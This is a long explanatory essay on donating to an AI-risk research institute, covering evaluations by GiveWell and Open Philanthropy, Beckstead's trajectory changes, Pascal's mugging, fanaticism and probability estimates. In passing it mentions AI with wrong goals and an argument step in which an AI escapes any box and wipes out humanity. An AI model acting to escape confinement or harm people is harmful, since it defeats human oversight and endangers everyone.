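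Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom, who also thought the two organisations worked well together but said that if one were about to go under, that would probably be the one to fund. His answer is more useful to a donor because it addresses where the next dollar should go. A $1,000 donation barely changes what either group needs, so someone maximising expected value should give it all to whichever would currently gain more from it, even if the two groups are complementary.

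Karnofsky wanted donors to compare the institute with every organisation asking for money, whatever its cause. To those determined to fund existential risk work, he suggested a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor can recommend grants later. If the fund had "existential risk" in its name, anyone considering starting a new organisation would see that money was available. He thought the effect on incentives alone made withholding donations better for the institute's mission than giving them, but he didn't want the institute to lose all its funding.

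Muehlhauser replied that in the United States the charity holding such a fund doesn't have to follow the donor's wishes, though it often does. His more important point was that reforming the institute would probably be easier than replacing it. It already had donors, staff and years of experience with a mission that sounded like science fiction to most people. Starving it just as it was improving would waste all that. (He acknowledged that it also had a bad reputation, which a new group could start without.)

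Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's positions are closer than they look. Karnofsky had reviewed an organisation with a poor record, and Muehlhauser was asking donors to judge it by changes less than a year old. A donor who held the money for a year or two could have found out whether the changes lasted, but the donation would have arrived later, and that delay matters more the sooner one expects advanced AI.

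In the discussion of *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, a member who used to believe in giving the institute every spare dollar said he had stopped donating automatically. He was thinking of eventually starting a rival charity, partly because he thought competition might be good for charities and partly because Vassar hadn't seemed interested in his ideas. Another participant had donated 26% of his gross income the year before and described himself as a regular person, not an ascetic.

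### When a donation does harm

Ian Turner's question in 2010 on GiveWell's blog, what if the charity itself ended up bringing about the end of life, applies to more than the probability of success. The size of the future multiplies harm exactly as it multiplies benefit. Take Bostrom's Earth-only total of 10^16 lives, and suppose a dollar either lowers or raises the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If the chance that it helps is 51%, the expected gain is

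$$(0.51 - 0.49) \times 10^{-9} \times 10^{16} = 200{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

If the chance of getting the direction right is 49%, the result is an expected loss of 200,000 lives. Nobody in 2012 could distinguish that case from one with an expected gain. Larger stakes make it more important to get the direction right, but they don't make the right direction easier to identify.

Karnofsky thought that if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would probably increase that risk, because the institute encouraged people to build all-powerful agents from untested theory. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent at over 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked the proof that it was Friendly. The designers might have formalised the wrong values, or the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world, and there would be no chance to experiment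 first.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and listed several more ways it could fail, but argued that not trying is worse because somebody will eventually build a powerful AI anyway. This argument holds if the institute's research makes that AI safer. It doesn't cover the case where the research leads someone who would otherwise have built a tool to build a dangerous agent.

Harm could also come from much more ordinary causes. A LessWrong critic of both the institute and the Oxford group argued that donors who fund organisations without enough accountability may increase existential risk. Years later, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's work with the foundation Good Ventures, said it believed the institute's writing about AI risk had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them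 with the institute.

The objection doesn't show that donors should avoid the cause. Other charities also have long-term effects, some of them bad, and keeping the money affects the future too. But donors who accept the stakes still need to know what an organisation will do. Many supporters didn't know this, partly because they had little to observe. *Future People and Giving*, a donor's blog post, is sceptical of the institute for this reason. The donor thought that most charities fail despite good intentions, and he could find no measure of whether one working on a very unpredictable future risk was succeeding.

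### Beckstead's amendment

In May 2013 Nick Beckstead argued that even Bostrom's first step needed changing, because avoiding extinction may not be the only way to make a lasting difference to the future. He called any persistent change in how the world develops a "trajectory change". The American constitution is an example, since the men who wrote it could easily have written something different, and it became hard to replace once it existed. Edison's light bulb is not an example, because somebody else would soon have invented it.

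A small improvement that lasts can compete with a small cut in risk. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives and p the chance that it does. Making that future better by a fraction g gains p × g × V, while cutting the risk of extinction by Δp gains Δp × V. The two are equal when

$$\Delta p = p \times g$$

The size of the future again cancels out. If p is 80%, permanently making the future one millionth better is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.8 in a million.

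Beckstead concluded that making the lasting features of the future as good as possible matters most, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't show extinction risk to be the best place to start. He suggested that better education, science and politics might produce many small, unpredictable improvements. He argued that people who cared about the far future should take this broad approach more seriously, but he didn't claim it was better than work on specific existential risks, which he still thought was promising.

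He had sent a draft to Bostrom, who wasn't much troubled. Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and gives no useful guidance. He said that being permanently stuck in a very bad state already counted as an existential catastrophe. His idea works best if possible futures are mostly either very good or very bad, and he thought many good civilisations might gradually approach the best outcome anyway. He added that his principle had never required people to reduce risk by direct means.

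LessWrong readers pressed Beckstead for examples of lasting damage that later people couldn't repair. He suggested a legal system that favours some groups and can be changed only by an enormous majority, or an early division of resources by wealth that leaves most resources with people who use them badly. He later apologised for being defensive and accepted that people with good values would probably find and fix most flaws in their civilisation. That concession helps his critics, but it doesn't rule out lasting damage from changes in values, which later people might not want to reverse.

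Yudkowsky thought one good existential risk project was enough to restore the old ranking, because if any such project beat the broad approaches, a donor could ignore everything except effects on existential risk. Muehlhauser argued that AI would probably determine most of what lasts, so we would influence the far future almost entirely through our effects on AI. Someone had told him that malaria nets might do more for the development of AI, through their indirect effects, than research on AI risk. He found this implausible but admitted that nobody understood such effects well.

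If Salamon's numbers were correct, he was clearly right. She implied that $1,000 cut the risk of extinction by about one in a million, and it is hard to believe that $1,000 worth of nets makes the whole future one millionth better. But her figure was the most doubtful one, and if it was many thousands of times too high, the comparison becomes much closer.

Beckstead told Yudkowsky that his own interest in AI risk didn't depend heavily on astronomical stakes. He had met a number of people whose interest did, and he wrote the post for them.

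### Karnofsky's grants to the institute

Karnofsky also became more interested in the far future. In a GiveWell post (2014), he wrote that people who had improved the world in past centuries had probably done more good for later generations than for their own, and he expected this pattern to continue. He saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's reasoning and gave it some weight, but he didn't let it dominate his decisions because it relied on specific predictions about the distant future that had little support.

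Karnofsky preferred to work on global catastrophic risks, a wider category that includes disasters humanity would survive. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), a published transcript, covers the difference. For a donor who doesn't think nearly all value lies in the far future, a disaster that kills a billion people is a priority whether or not it threatens everyone else.

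By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which now called AI risk an outstanding cause. That August, Open Philanthropy awarded the institute $500,000, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had ever received. Beckstead was the grant's main investigator.

The investigation was far more thorough than anything donors could do in 2011. The institute chose five of its best recent results, and Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to help assess them. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The reviewers mostly found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. The combined output was roughly what a clever, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The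 institute had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for awarding the smaller sum anyway:

- Its own assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the work, and the adviser who had thought about the subject longest was the most optimistic.
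- The institute might bring more researchers, and more varied ideas, into a neglected field.
- Its research might improve, particularly with a new programme on machine learning.
- It had helped to explain early on why giving an AI the right goals is hard, and the advisers generally agreed that this deserved some support.
- Its staff had put a great deal of time into the review.

None of these reasons depends on the number of future lives. Most concern what an organisation had done and might do next, which is the kind of reason Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. They also show that his review had missed some of the institute's influence. Open Philanthropy said that informal conversations with the institute had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk at all. The writing and networking that Karnofsky had thought disconnected from the institute's goals had thus helped persuade him and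 a large funder to take up the cause. This influence does not show whether the institute made a catastrophe less likely.

Open Philanthropy made a larger grant to the institute in October 2017, giving $3.75 million over three years to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of the institute's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research overall, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

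In February 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded the institute a further $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). Its view of the basic arguments for and against funding the institute had changed little.

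## Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

LessWrong members knew from the start about a weakness in expected value reasoning, because Yudkowsky had described it more than a year before the forum opened. Someone who multiplies every payoff by its probability and always picks the action with the highest total can be persuaded to hand their wallet to any stranger who claims that enough is at stake, however unlikely the claim.

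### The mugger and his number

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2007 post on Overcoming Bias. A stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. He is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying him.

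The arrows are a notation by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it.

Nobody could write out 3^^^3 in ordinary digits, since the known universe has far too few atoms. The mugger's number has one more arrow.

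The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of eternal happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. A common reply to Pascal is that for every god who rewards believers there might be another who rewards atheists, and since both rewards are infinite, they cancel out. The number of lives the mugger threatens is finite, so to cancel out, the chance that paying him saves those people and the chance that it kills them would have to match almost perfectly. Commenters under the post argued that they do match. One answer was that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest difference is enough to favor paying.

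The obvious response is to give the story a very low probability. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that would need a rule for calculating that probability, and he considered Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor that treats each hypothesis as a computer program. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis has a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of about 2^-K, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But the prior depends only on the program's length, not on the time or memory needed to run it, and a very short program can produce 3^^^3.

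Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits. Its prior probability is then about 10^-301, and a promise to save a googol lives (10^100) is worth only 10^-201 of a life. If he promises a googolplex instead, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros, the story gets only a few bits longer. Ignoring those bits, the expected number of lives is

$$10^{-301} \times 10^{10^{100}} = 10^{10^{100} - 301}$$

which for all practical purposes is still a googolplex. The table shows how long a story has to be before its improbability cancels the promise.

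| Lives promised | Length of story that cancels them |
|---|---|
| 10^16 (Bostrom's Earth-only total) | 53 bits |
| 10^52 (Bostrom's largest total) | 173 bits |
| A googol | 332 bits |
| A googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he should have made this clearer, because many readers thought the mugging was about any large number. Only numbers on the scale of a googolplex or larger are too big for the simplicity rule to offset, and Bostrom's totals are smaller than that. Whether the institute's case for donations had a similar fault is a separate question. Yudkowsky had also meant to describe a more general problem than a mugger's threat. If payoffs can grow faster than probabilities shrink, each stranger hypothesis adds more to the expected value than the one before, and the sum never converges. An AI that calculated this way could not rank even its ordinary options.

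Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem with three friends in 2006 and had no solution. He wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. A person can instinctively dismiss the mugger, but an AI would lack that instinct unless its designers knew how to describe it.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the story as a dialogue in a philosophy journal and credited Yudkowsky with the name. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet. According to Yudkowsky, the mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, which is small enough for a simplicity rule to handle. The dialogue still poses a problem for anyone who estimates probabilities by intuition, because few people trust their own judgement to one part in 10^18.

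One fairly good reply to the mugger is that even a person who chases tiny chances of vast payoffs should probably keep the five dollars for a better long shot. Someone in a later LessWrong thread pointed out that if you pay him, you won't have the money when a more convincing mugger turns up who can make glowing letters appear in the air. Another argued that if payoffs this large are possible, a man begging for your money is an unlikely way to get them. But a person who followed this reasoning would spend their life looking for long shots, which is the result that seemed absurd in the first place.

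### A donation with a tiny chance

Philosophers now call the underlying view fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defined it by comparing two lotteries:

- The safe lottery gives value v for certain.
- The risky lottery gives value V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing.

Fanaticism is the claim that for every ε above zero, however tiny, and every finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the risky lottery better. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because the risky lottery wins as soon as

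$$V > \frac{v}{\varepsilon}$$

Wilkinson's example is a choice between two ways to spend a $2,000 donation. Spending it on mosquito nets will certainly save one life (a simplification he makes for the argument). Spending it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. The version below uses finite numbers. The chances are invented, and the first two totals are Bostrom's.

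| Chance that the $2,000 succeeds | Lives if it does | Expected lives | Better than one sure life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 10^16 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 10^-20 | 10^16 | 0.0001 | No |
| 10^-20 | 10^52 | 10^32 | Yes |
| 10^-100 | 10^52 | 10^-48 | No |
| 10^-100 | 10^101 | 10 | Yes |

A donor can accept the first row of the table, or even the third, without being a fanatic. Fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize makes up for any chance of success, however small. A donor who accepts a chance of 10^-100 lets somebody die of malaria, almost certainly for nothing.

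### Putting a limit on utility

The tidiest solution is to put an upper and a lower limit on utility. The mugger then can't make his threat arbitrarily important by naming larger numbers, and the expected value sum converges.

LessWrong members tested this with a simple formula in which n people living good lives have a utility of 1 − 1/n². Ten people for certain are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3^^^3 people and a 10% chance of nobody is worth about 0.9. Someone with this utility function would therefore give up nearly 3^^^3 lives to avoid a 10% risk of there being nobody, which seemed quite wrong to the member who worked it out.

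A defender can choose a formula that levels off later, such as n/(n + S), where n is the number of people and S is a trillion. For populations much smaller than a trillion, twice as many people are worth about twice as much, so the formula barely changes how ordinary charity is valued. But no outcome, however large, is worth more than about a trillion lives at the ordinary rate, so the donor can ignore any promise with a probability well below one in a trillion. All of Bostrom's totals from 10^16 upwards have almost the same value. These results depend on S, and it is hard to justify choosing a trillion instead of a million or 10^40.

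Beckstead, who had amended Bostrom's argument in 2013, later examined this escape with the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). They pointed out that a limit on total value makes the importance of what we do here depend on events we can't affect. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, total value may already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. With the formula above, 100 trillion happy people elsewhere would make each life on Earth count for about a ten-thousandth as much. They were even more doubtful about a limit on badness, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. The escape needs that limit too, because the original mugger threatens deaths.

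### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid the problem is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and a few philosophers still defend it. It matches what most people do, and it is enough on its own to justify refusing the mugger.

The size of a probability depends on how someone divides up the risk, which is a problem for using a threshold to dismiss small probabilities. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century, or roughly 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, a planner who thinks in minutes would dismiss a danger that one who thinks in centuries would take seriously.

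Donations divide up in the same way. At Salamon's rate, a $500 donation cuts the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1.75 million, so a donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million should disregard that reduction. A thousand such donors should all do the same, even though their combined gifts would pay for a year of the institute's work and, by her estimate, cut the risk by 1 in 1,750. A defender of the threshold could apply it to the whole project instead of each gift, but would then need a rule for where a project begins and ends.

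Beckstead and Thomas found a further problem with ignoring improbable outcomes. Suppose the devil offers you ten more years of happy life with probability one half. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable, so someone who discards every improbable outcome would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas constructed a version they thought more defensible, which ignores only the best and worst results that together have a very small probability, except to break ties. But under this version, when the chance of a good outcome falls from just above the threshold to just below it, no increase in the size of the prize can compensate.

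### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson, the other main writer on Overcoming Bias, proposed changing the probabilities instead. He did so in a comment two days after Yudkowsky's post, according to the date in an encyclopedia entry, *Pascal's mugging*. Others had suggested a low prior for any world in which huge numbers of people get hurt. Hanson's idea concerned the person making the choice. If the fate of N people depends on one individual, then only a handful of those N can be that individual, so the prior chance that you are the one is about 1 in N. This is the leverage penalty, and it removes the mugger's advantage:

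$$\frac{1}{N} \times N = 1$$

Whatever number of lives the mugger names, the expected number saved by paying him stays at about one before any evidence comes in. If he then does something that is a million times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying, paying him saves a million expected lives, whether he claims to hold 3^^^3 lives or many more.

Yudkowsky thought this was the best rationale anyone had offered, but in 2013 he explained what was wrong with it. He imagined the mugger offering to save a googolplex lives and then tearing open the sky above the street to prove his powers. Someone who had given the mugger's story a prior of one in a googolplex would still have to call him a liar, because overcoming that prior would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Human senses take in roughly a million bits a second, or about 3 × 10^15 over a century, so no experience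 a person could have would be enough.

The same penalty could require rejecting well-supported scientific theories. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. People alive today could then affect a googolplex lives, so a colleague who applies the penalty has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

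Yudkowsky found a partial repair, in which a person who sees the sky split open can still believe the mugger is lying and pay him anyway, because evidence favouring the mugger's claim by a billion to one raises the expected value of paying to a billion lives. Their behaviour is then sensible but their beliefs are peculiar, since they pay while thinking it almost infinitely unlikely to help. Yudkowsky said this made him nervous. He would pay too, but he would also conclude that his original probability had been a mistake. He admitted that this was logically incoherent and thought it excusable in a mind with limited computing power.

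The penalty also has to be combined with the simplicity rule. On its own, it allows a hypothesis for every possible number of lives, each contributing about one expected life, so the total is still infinite. One reader called the whole construction a clumsy patch. He argued that if a theory of belief and a theory of decision together give absurd answers, at least one of them is false, and somebody should find out which before building an AI on them. Yudkowsky had invited better suggestions but knew of none.

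### The penalty and the long future

The leverage penalty is severe for existential risk, but evidence can overcome it. A LessWrong comment calculated that a scenario in which you affect 10^50 future lives needs 166 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of the improbability lies in being one of the roughly 100 billion humans who lived on Earth before space settlement. What you see around you is very strong evidence that you are one of them, because hardly anyone in a settled galaxy would see the same thing.

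The exception is if people in the far future run simulations of their ancestors. Then most of those who see such a room are inside a simulation, and their choices can't affect the real galaxy. The LessWrong comment argued that the penalty mainly favors this possibility. On its account, after a moderate amount of evidence for an existential risk charity, the most likely hypothesis is that you are in a simulation, so the penalty gives no particular reason to doubt the charity's account of how its work reduces risk. Yudkowsky was more cautious in his 2013 post. He thought the penalty doesn't force anyone to believe they are in a simulation when the stakes are of ordinary cosmic size.

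The effect on the value of the future is easy to calculate in a rough way. Suppose the future has room for N times the present population and spends a fraction f of it simulating people like us. For every original person there are then about f × N copies. Protecting the future works only for the original and gains up to N, while helping the people around you works for every copy and gains f × N. The ratio is

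$$\frac{N}{f \times N} = \frac{1}{f}$$

and the size of the future cancels out. If one part in a million goes to such simulations, securing the future is worth a million times as much as an equal benefit to the present population, which is a lot but nowhere near 10^38. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* develops this line of thought at length. It assumes that the copies choose as we do and that their welfare matters, and nobody has any evidence about f.

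The LessWrong comment jokingly concluded that if most of us are in simulations, a utilitarian should improve life in the scenes the simulators find most interesting, perhaps by paying for nicer rooms and better meals at decision theory conferences. Another member objected that 166 independent bits of evidence is a lot to require of a novel argument. The reply was that if human error makes such evidence unreachable, it also casts doubt on the prior of 10^-50, and a person should account for it in both places.

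### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer on decision theory, suggested that even a total utilitarian might have a reason to think Bostrom's numbers too small. In a post that the EA Forum dates to October 2014, he asked whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe was too small to care about.

People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate is now finite, roughly 10^120 operations. Dai imagined two people who, before that discovery, gave even odds to the universe supporting 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve cares only about herself. They agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Tom gladly risks the larger sum because money could do incomparably more good in the larger universe.

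Many people are partly Tom and partly Eve. Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested handling moral uncertainty with an imaginary parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Dai argued that the delegates who cared about astronomical waste would have made Tom's deal, giving up their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. We seem to live in the small one, so perhaps we should now act as if those delegates had given up their votes.

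Dai didn't accept the conclusion. He still cared about astronomical waste and asked whether he should. Commenters suggested several ways to avoid the conclusion. The universe might be infinite after all, or the deal might never have been enforceable, because someone who discovered that the universe was vast couldn't make themselves work much harder for the far future than they already did. Dai became more sceptical of the parliament, but he noted that a method that forbids such trades will sometimes choose one option when another is at least as good under every theory.

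His puzzle turns the mugger's reasoning against people who worry about the long-term future. If larger possible stakes always deserve priority, then 10^52 lives are negligible next to 3^^^3, and the case for caring about them withstands the argument no better than the case for malaria nets. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai suggested that a total utilitarian who rejects the deal could instead look for sources of value much greater than our universe can hold.

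### The devil's tickets

LessWrong members had looked for a rule that would let them refuse the mugger and still choose sensibly in other cases. Academic philosophers have since shown why it was so hard to find. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

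There are only three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of uncertain prospects must accept at least one of them:

- Recklessness, nearly the same thing as fanaticism, means making all the exchanges.
- Timidity means refusing one of them, so that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in the chance.
- Non-transitivity means holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

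They left non-transitivity mostly to others, though few people want a ranking that can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. They mainly showed how serious the problems with the other two options are.

Timidity requires rejecting some clear improvements, even though it looks like common sense. A timid theory might rank a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however vast. It would clearly be an improvement if winning the raffle saved 10,000 people, except that in one win in a hundred the mechanism failed and saved only 999. A second change could raise the usual result to 100,000 and lower the failure result to 998. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the usual result by ten and saving one fewer person in the rare failure, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. The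 theory ranked that kind of gamble no higher than the original raffle, so it has to reject at least one of the improvements.

Recklessness creates problems beyond Pascal's mugging. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each toss. The game's expected value is infinite although every possible prize is finite, so an expected value maximiser should prefer playing to receiving any prize the game could pay out. Beckstead and Thomas showed that reckless theories generally have this kind of problem, including those that don't use expected value. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good, as in Pascal's original wager. A person who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected value, and gives even slight credence to a reckless theory, will also act recklessly.

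Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that if you reject fanaticism, whether a gamble beats a sure good can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing you do will affect them. This could apply, for example, to a donor choosing between research and bed nets. Some ways of avoiding this problem leave a person unable to rank two options even though they know they would prefer one of them whatever they learned about the past.

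He doesn't give much weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, since people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These studies are good evidence that people can't feel the difference between small probabilities, which weakens the case against taking one-in-a-million long shots. They weaken it less when the chance is 10^-100, because even a person with perfect judgement might refuse to let someone die for odds that small.

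### Positions in between

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) used stochastic dominance, a principle that almost everyone accepts, to keep much of expected value reasoning without its extremes. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

Taken alone, a 10% chance of 20 units doesn't dominate one unit for certain, because the sure option is more likely to yield at least one. But a person who cares about the total value of the world is already very uncertain about that total. If that uncertainty is broad enough, the 10% gamble raises the chance that the total passes any given level by about twice as much as the sure unit does, so the gamble is better at every level. This reasoning fails for a tiny chance of a gigantic payoff, because a gamble can never raise the chance of passing any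 level by more than its own probability. Tarsney concluded that rational people must accept many gambles with the higher expected value, but need not accept those that depend on sufficiently small probabilities. How small depends on how uncertain they are about everything else.

Others have gone back to the mugger's credibility. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, defends extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken, and its writer invites anyone who disagrees to get in touch and be ready to hand over a lot of cash. The post concedes that low priors for huge payoffs won't remove every reckless gamble, and that later evidence could raise them. Those are much the same limits that Yudkowsky had found in Hanson's penalty. (Karnofsky's proposal, to adjust rough estimates towards what one expected beforehand, also works on beliefs and not on values.)

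Tarsney has more recently argued against a general ban on fanaticism. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, such a ban conflicts with extremely plausible principles, but this doesn't prove fanaticism true. He prefers a middle position, permissivism, on which a person may have no settled preference between a sure good and a remote chance of a vast one. Rationality then allows a range of attitudes and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. One donor may pursue a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future while another buys mosquito nets, without either making a mistake, but permissivism doesn't settle which of them a third donor should copy.

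## Did the case rest on a tiny probability?

Fanaticism is a problem for the institute's case only if somebody asked donors to act on a tiny chance. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the institute's supporters commonly made that request. They told him that even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that the institute would be a good investment at a tiny probability of success. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging. He also thought many of the differences between supporters of GiveWell's top charities and supporters of the institute came from disagreement about such reasoning.

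Karnofsky didn't name the people who had told him this. Paul Crowley said something similar in a 2010 comment on GiveWell's blog, but he required the reduction in risk to be non-negligible.

By Karnofsky's account, Vassar and Yudkowsky both rejected the argument from a small probability of a large impact, and prominent people at the institute believed that donors should support the institute only if they thought it was a strong organisation making strong arguments. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser confirmed that some of its leading figures, including Yudkowsky, didn't use such arguments, and added, "We in fact argue that the probability of a large impact is not tiny."

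### Yudkowsky's own statements

Yudkowsky had been objecting to the comparison with Pascal's wager since a post that *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy* dates to March 2009. He kept hearing it in discussions of cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. When somebody mentioned the possible payoff of a thousand extra years of life, somebody else would ask whether that wasn't Pascal's wager. He answered that the wager fails because the Christian God is a complicated hypothesis with a tiny probability, and because other gods, just as unlikely, would punish the same belief. He didn't count the large payoff as a flaw, since a large payoff doesn't by itself make an outcome unlikely.

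A commenter thought this was unfair to sceptics. If an advocate names a huge payoff and offers nothing like a probability calculation, the comparison with Pascal is reasonable. That describes well what Karnofsky's supporters did when they said that even a tiny chance was enough.

Yudkowsky later repeated the point in a comment now titled *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. The comment also raises a more serious difficulty. If the payoff is finite, a wager of this kind only works on people who give the story a high enough probability, so its victims have usually overestimated that probability. The example was a "silly high" prior of 1 in 2,000. (A LessWrong reader had arrived at the same figure for the chance that doubling the institute's budget for a year would avert extinction.) On this view, Muehlhauser still had to show that his "not tiny" probability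 was right, because anyone who falls for such a story would also say the probability was not tiny.

Karnofsky also cited an early 2011 interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez as evidence that Yudkowsky rejected the argument, but the interview is less clear than that, because one passage, read alone, makes the same argument. Baez was worried about the mass extinction of species and wanted to know what he should work on. Yudkowsky compared a future in which 95% of today's species survive with one in which 80% do. He said that even a large probability of securing the 95% future was "just about impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities" of saving intelligent life from extinction or from an AI with the wrong goals.

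He gave a second reason in the same answer, which doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Millions of people already worked on the environment and almost nobody worked on some of the major existential risks, so one more person would make more difference there. (In *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, a LessWrong reader joked that Baez had found all this ably argued and presumably gone back to his daily pursuits. Baez replied that he had already decided to give those up, and was interviewing people to help him work out what to do instead.)

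Yudkowsky most clearly denied relying on a tiny probability later, in an online argument with the novelist Greg Egan. He wrote that he didn't think the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were small, and that they were "easily larger than 10%". He said that if somebody could show they were under 1%, he would drop AI until people had dealt with everything more realistic, and that other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology, would then deserve the money more.

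This conflicts less than it may seem with his 2002 message, in which he wrote that what matters to an altruist is how much one person can change the odds of success, not the overall odds. Nobody can take more than one percentage point off a 1% risk, so a low overall risk limits how much good anyone can do by working on it.

LessWrong members debated his 10%. One offered to bet against it at 1,000 to 1, although someone who bets against extinction never has to pay. Another asked for a calculation that would support even a 1% chance. A third listed the steps of the argument, from human-level AI to an AI that could escape any box and wipe out humanity if its goals called for it. Assuming civilisation lasted long enough to build one, this member couldn't see how a rational person would get an overall probability below about 12%.

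### Three probabilities

Even if everyone had agreed on 10%, they would have settled only one of three probabilities that the dispute ran together:

- the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it
- the chance that everyone working on the problem, taken together, prevents that catastrophe
- the chance that one donor's extra dollar decides the outcome.

Suppose the first is 10%, and $10 million of research would lower it to 9%. The whole effort then has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, the chance that a particular dollar is decisive is

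$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-9}$$

or one in a billion. The same person can therefore say, without contradiction, that the risk is large and that the chance of making a difference is minute. Salamon's estimate has the same structure.

| | AI causes catastrophe | The work prevents it | One dollar decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, work costs $10 million | 10% | 1% | 1 in a billion |
| Example, work costs $10 billion | 10% | 1% | 1 in a trillion |
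| Salamon, 2009 | 64% | 7% | 1.1 in a billion |

Yudkowsky's "easily larger than 10%" belongs in the first column. Karnofsky's supporters were talking about the institute's chance of success, which is part of the second, and a donor deciding what to do with $100 needs the third. Muehlhauser's "probability of a large impact" could mean any of the three. His claim is plausible if it is about AI, debatable if it is about the whole field, and false if it is about a single dollar, even on Salamon's optimistic figures.

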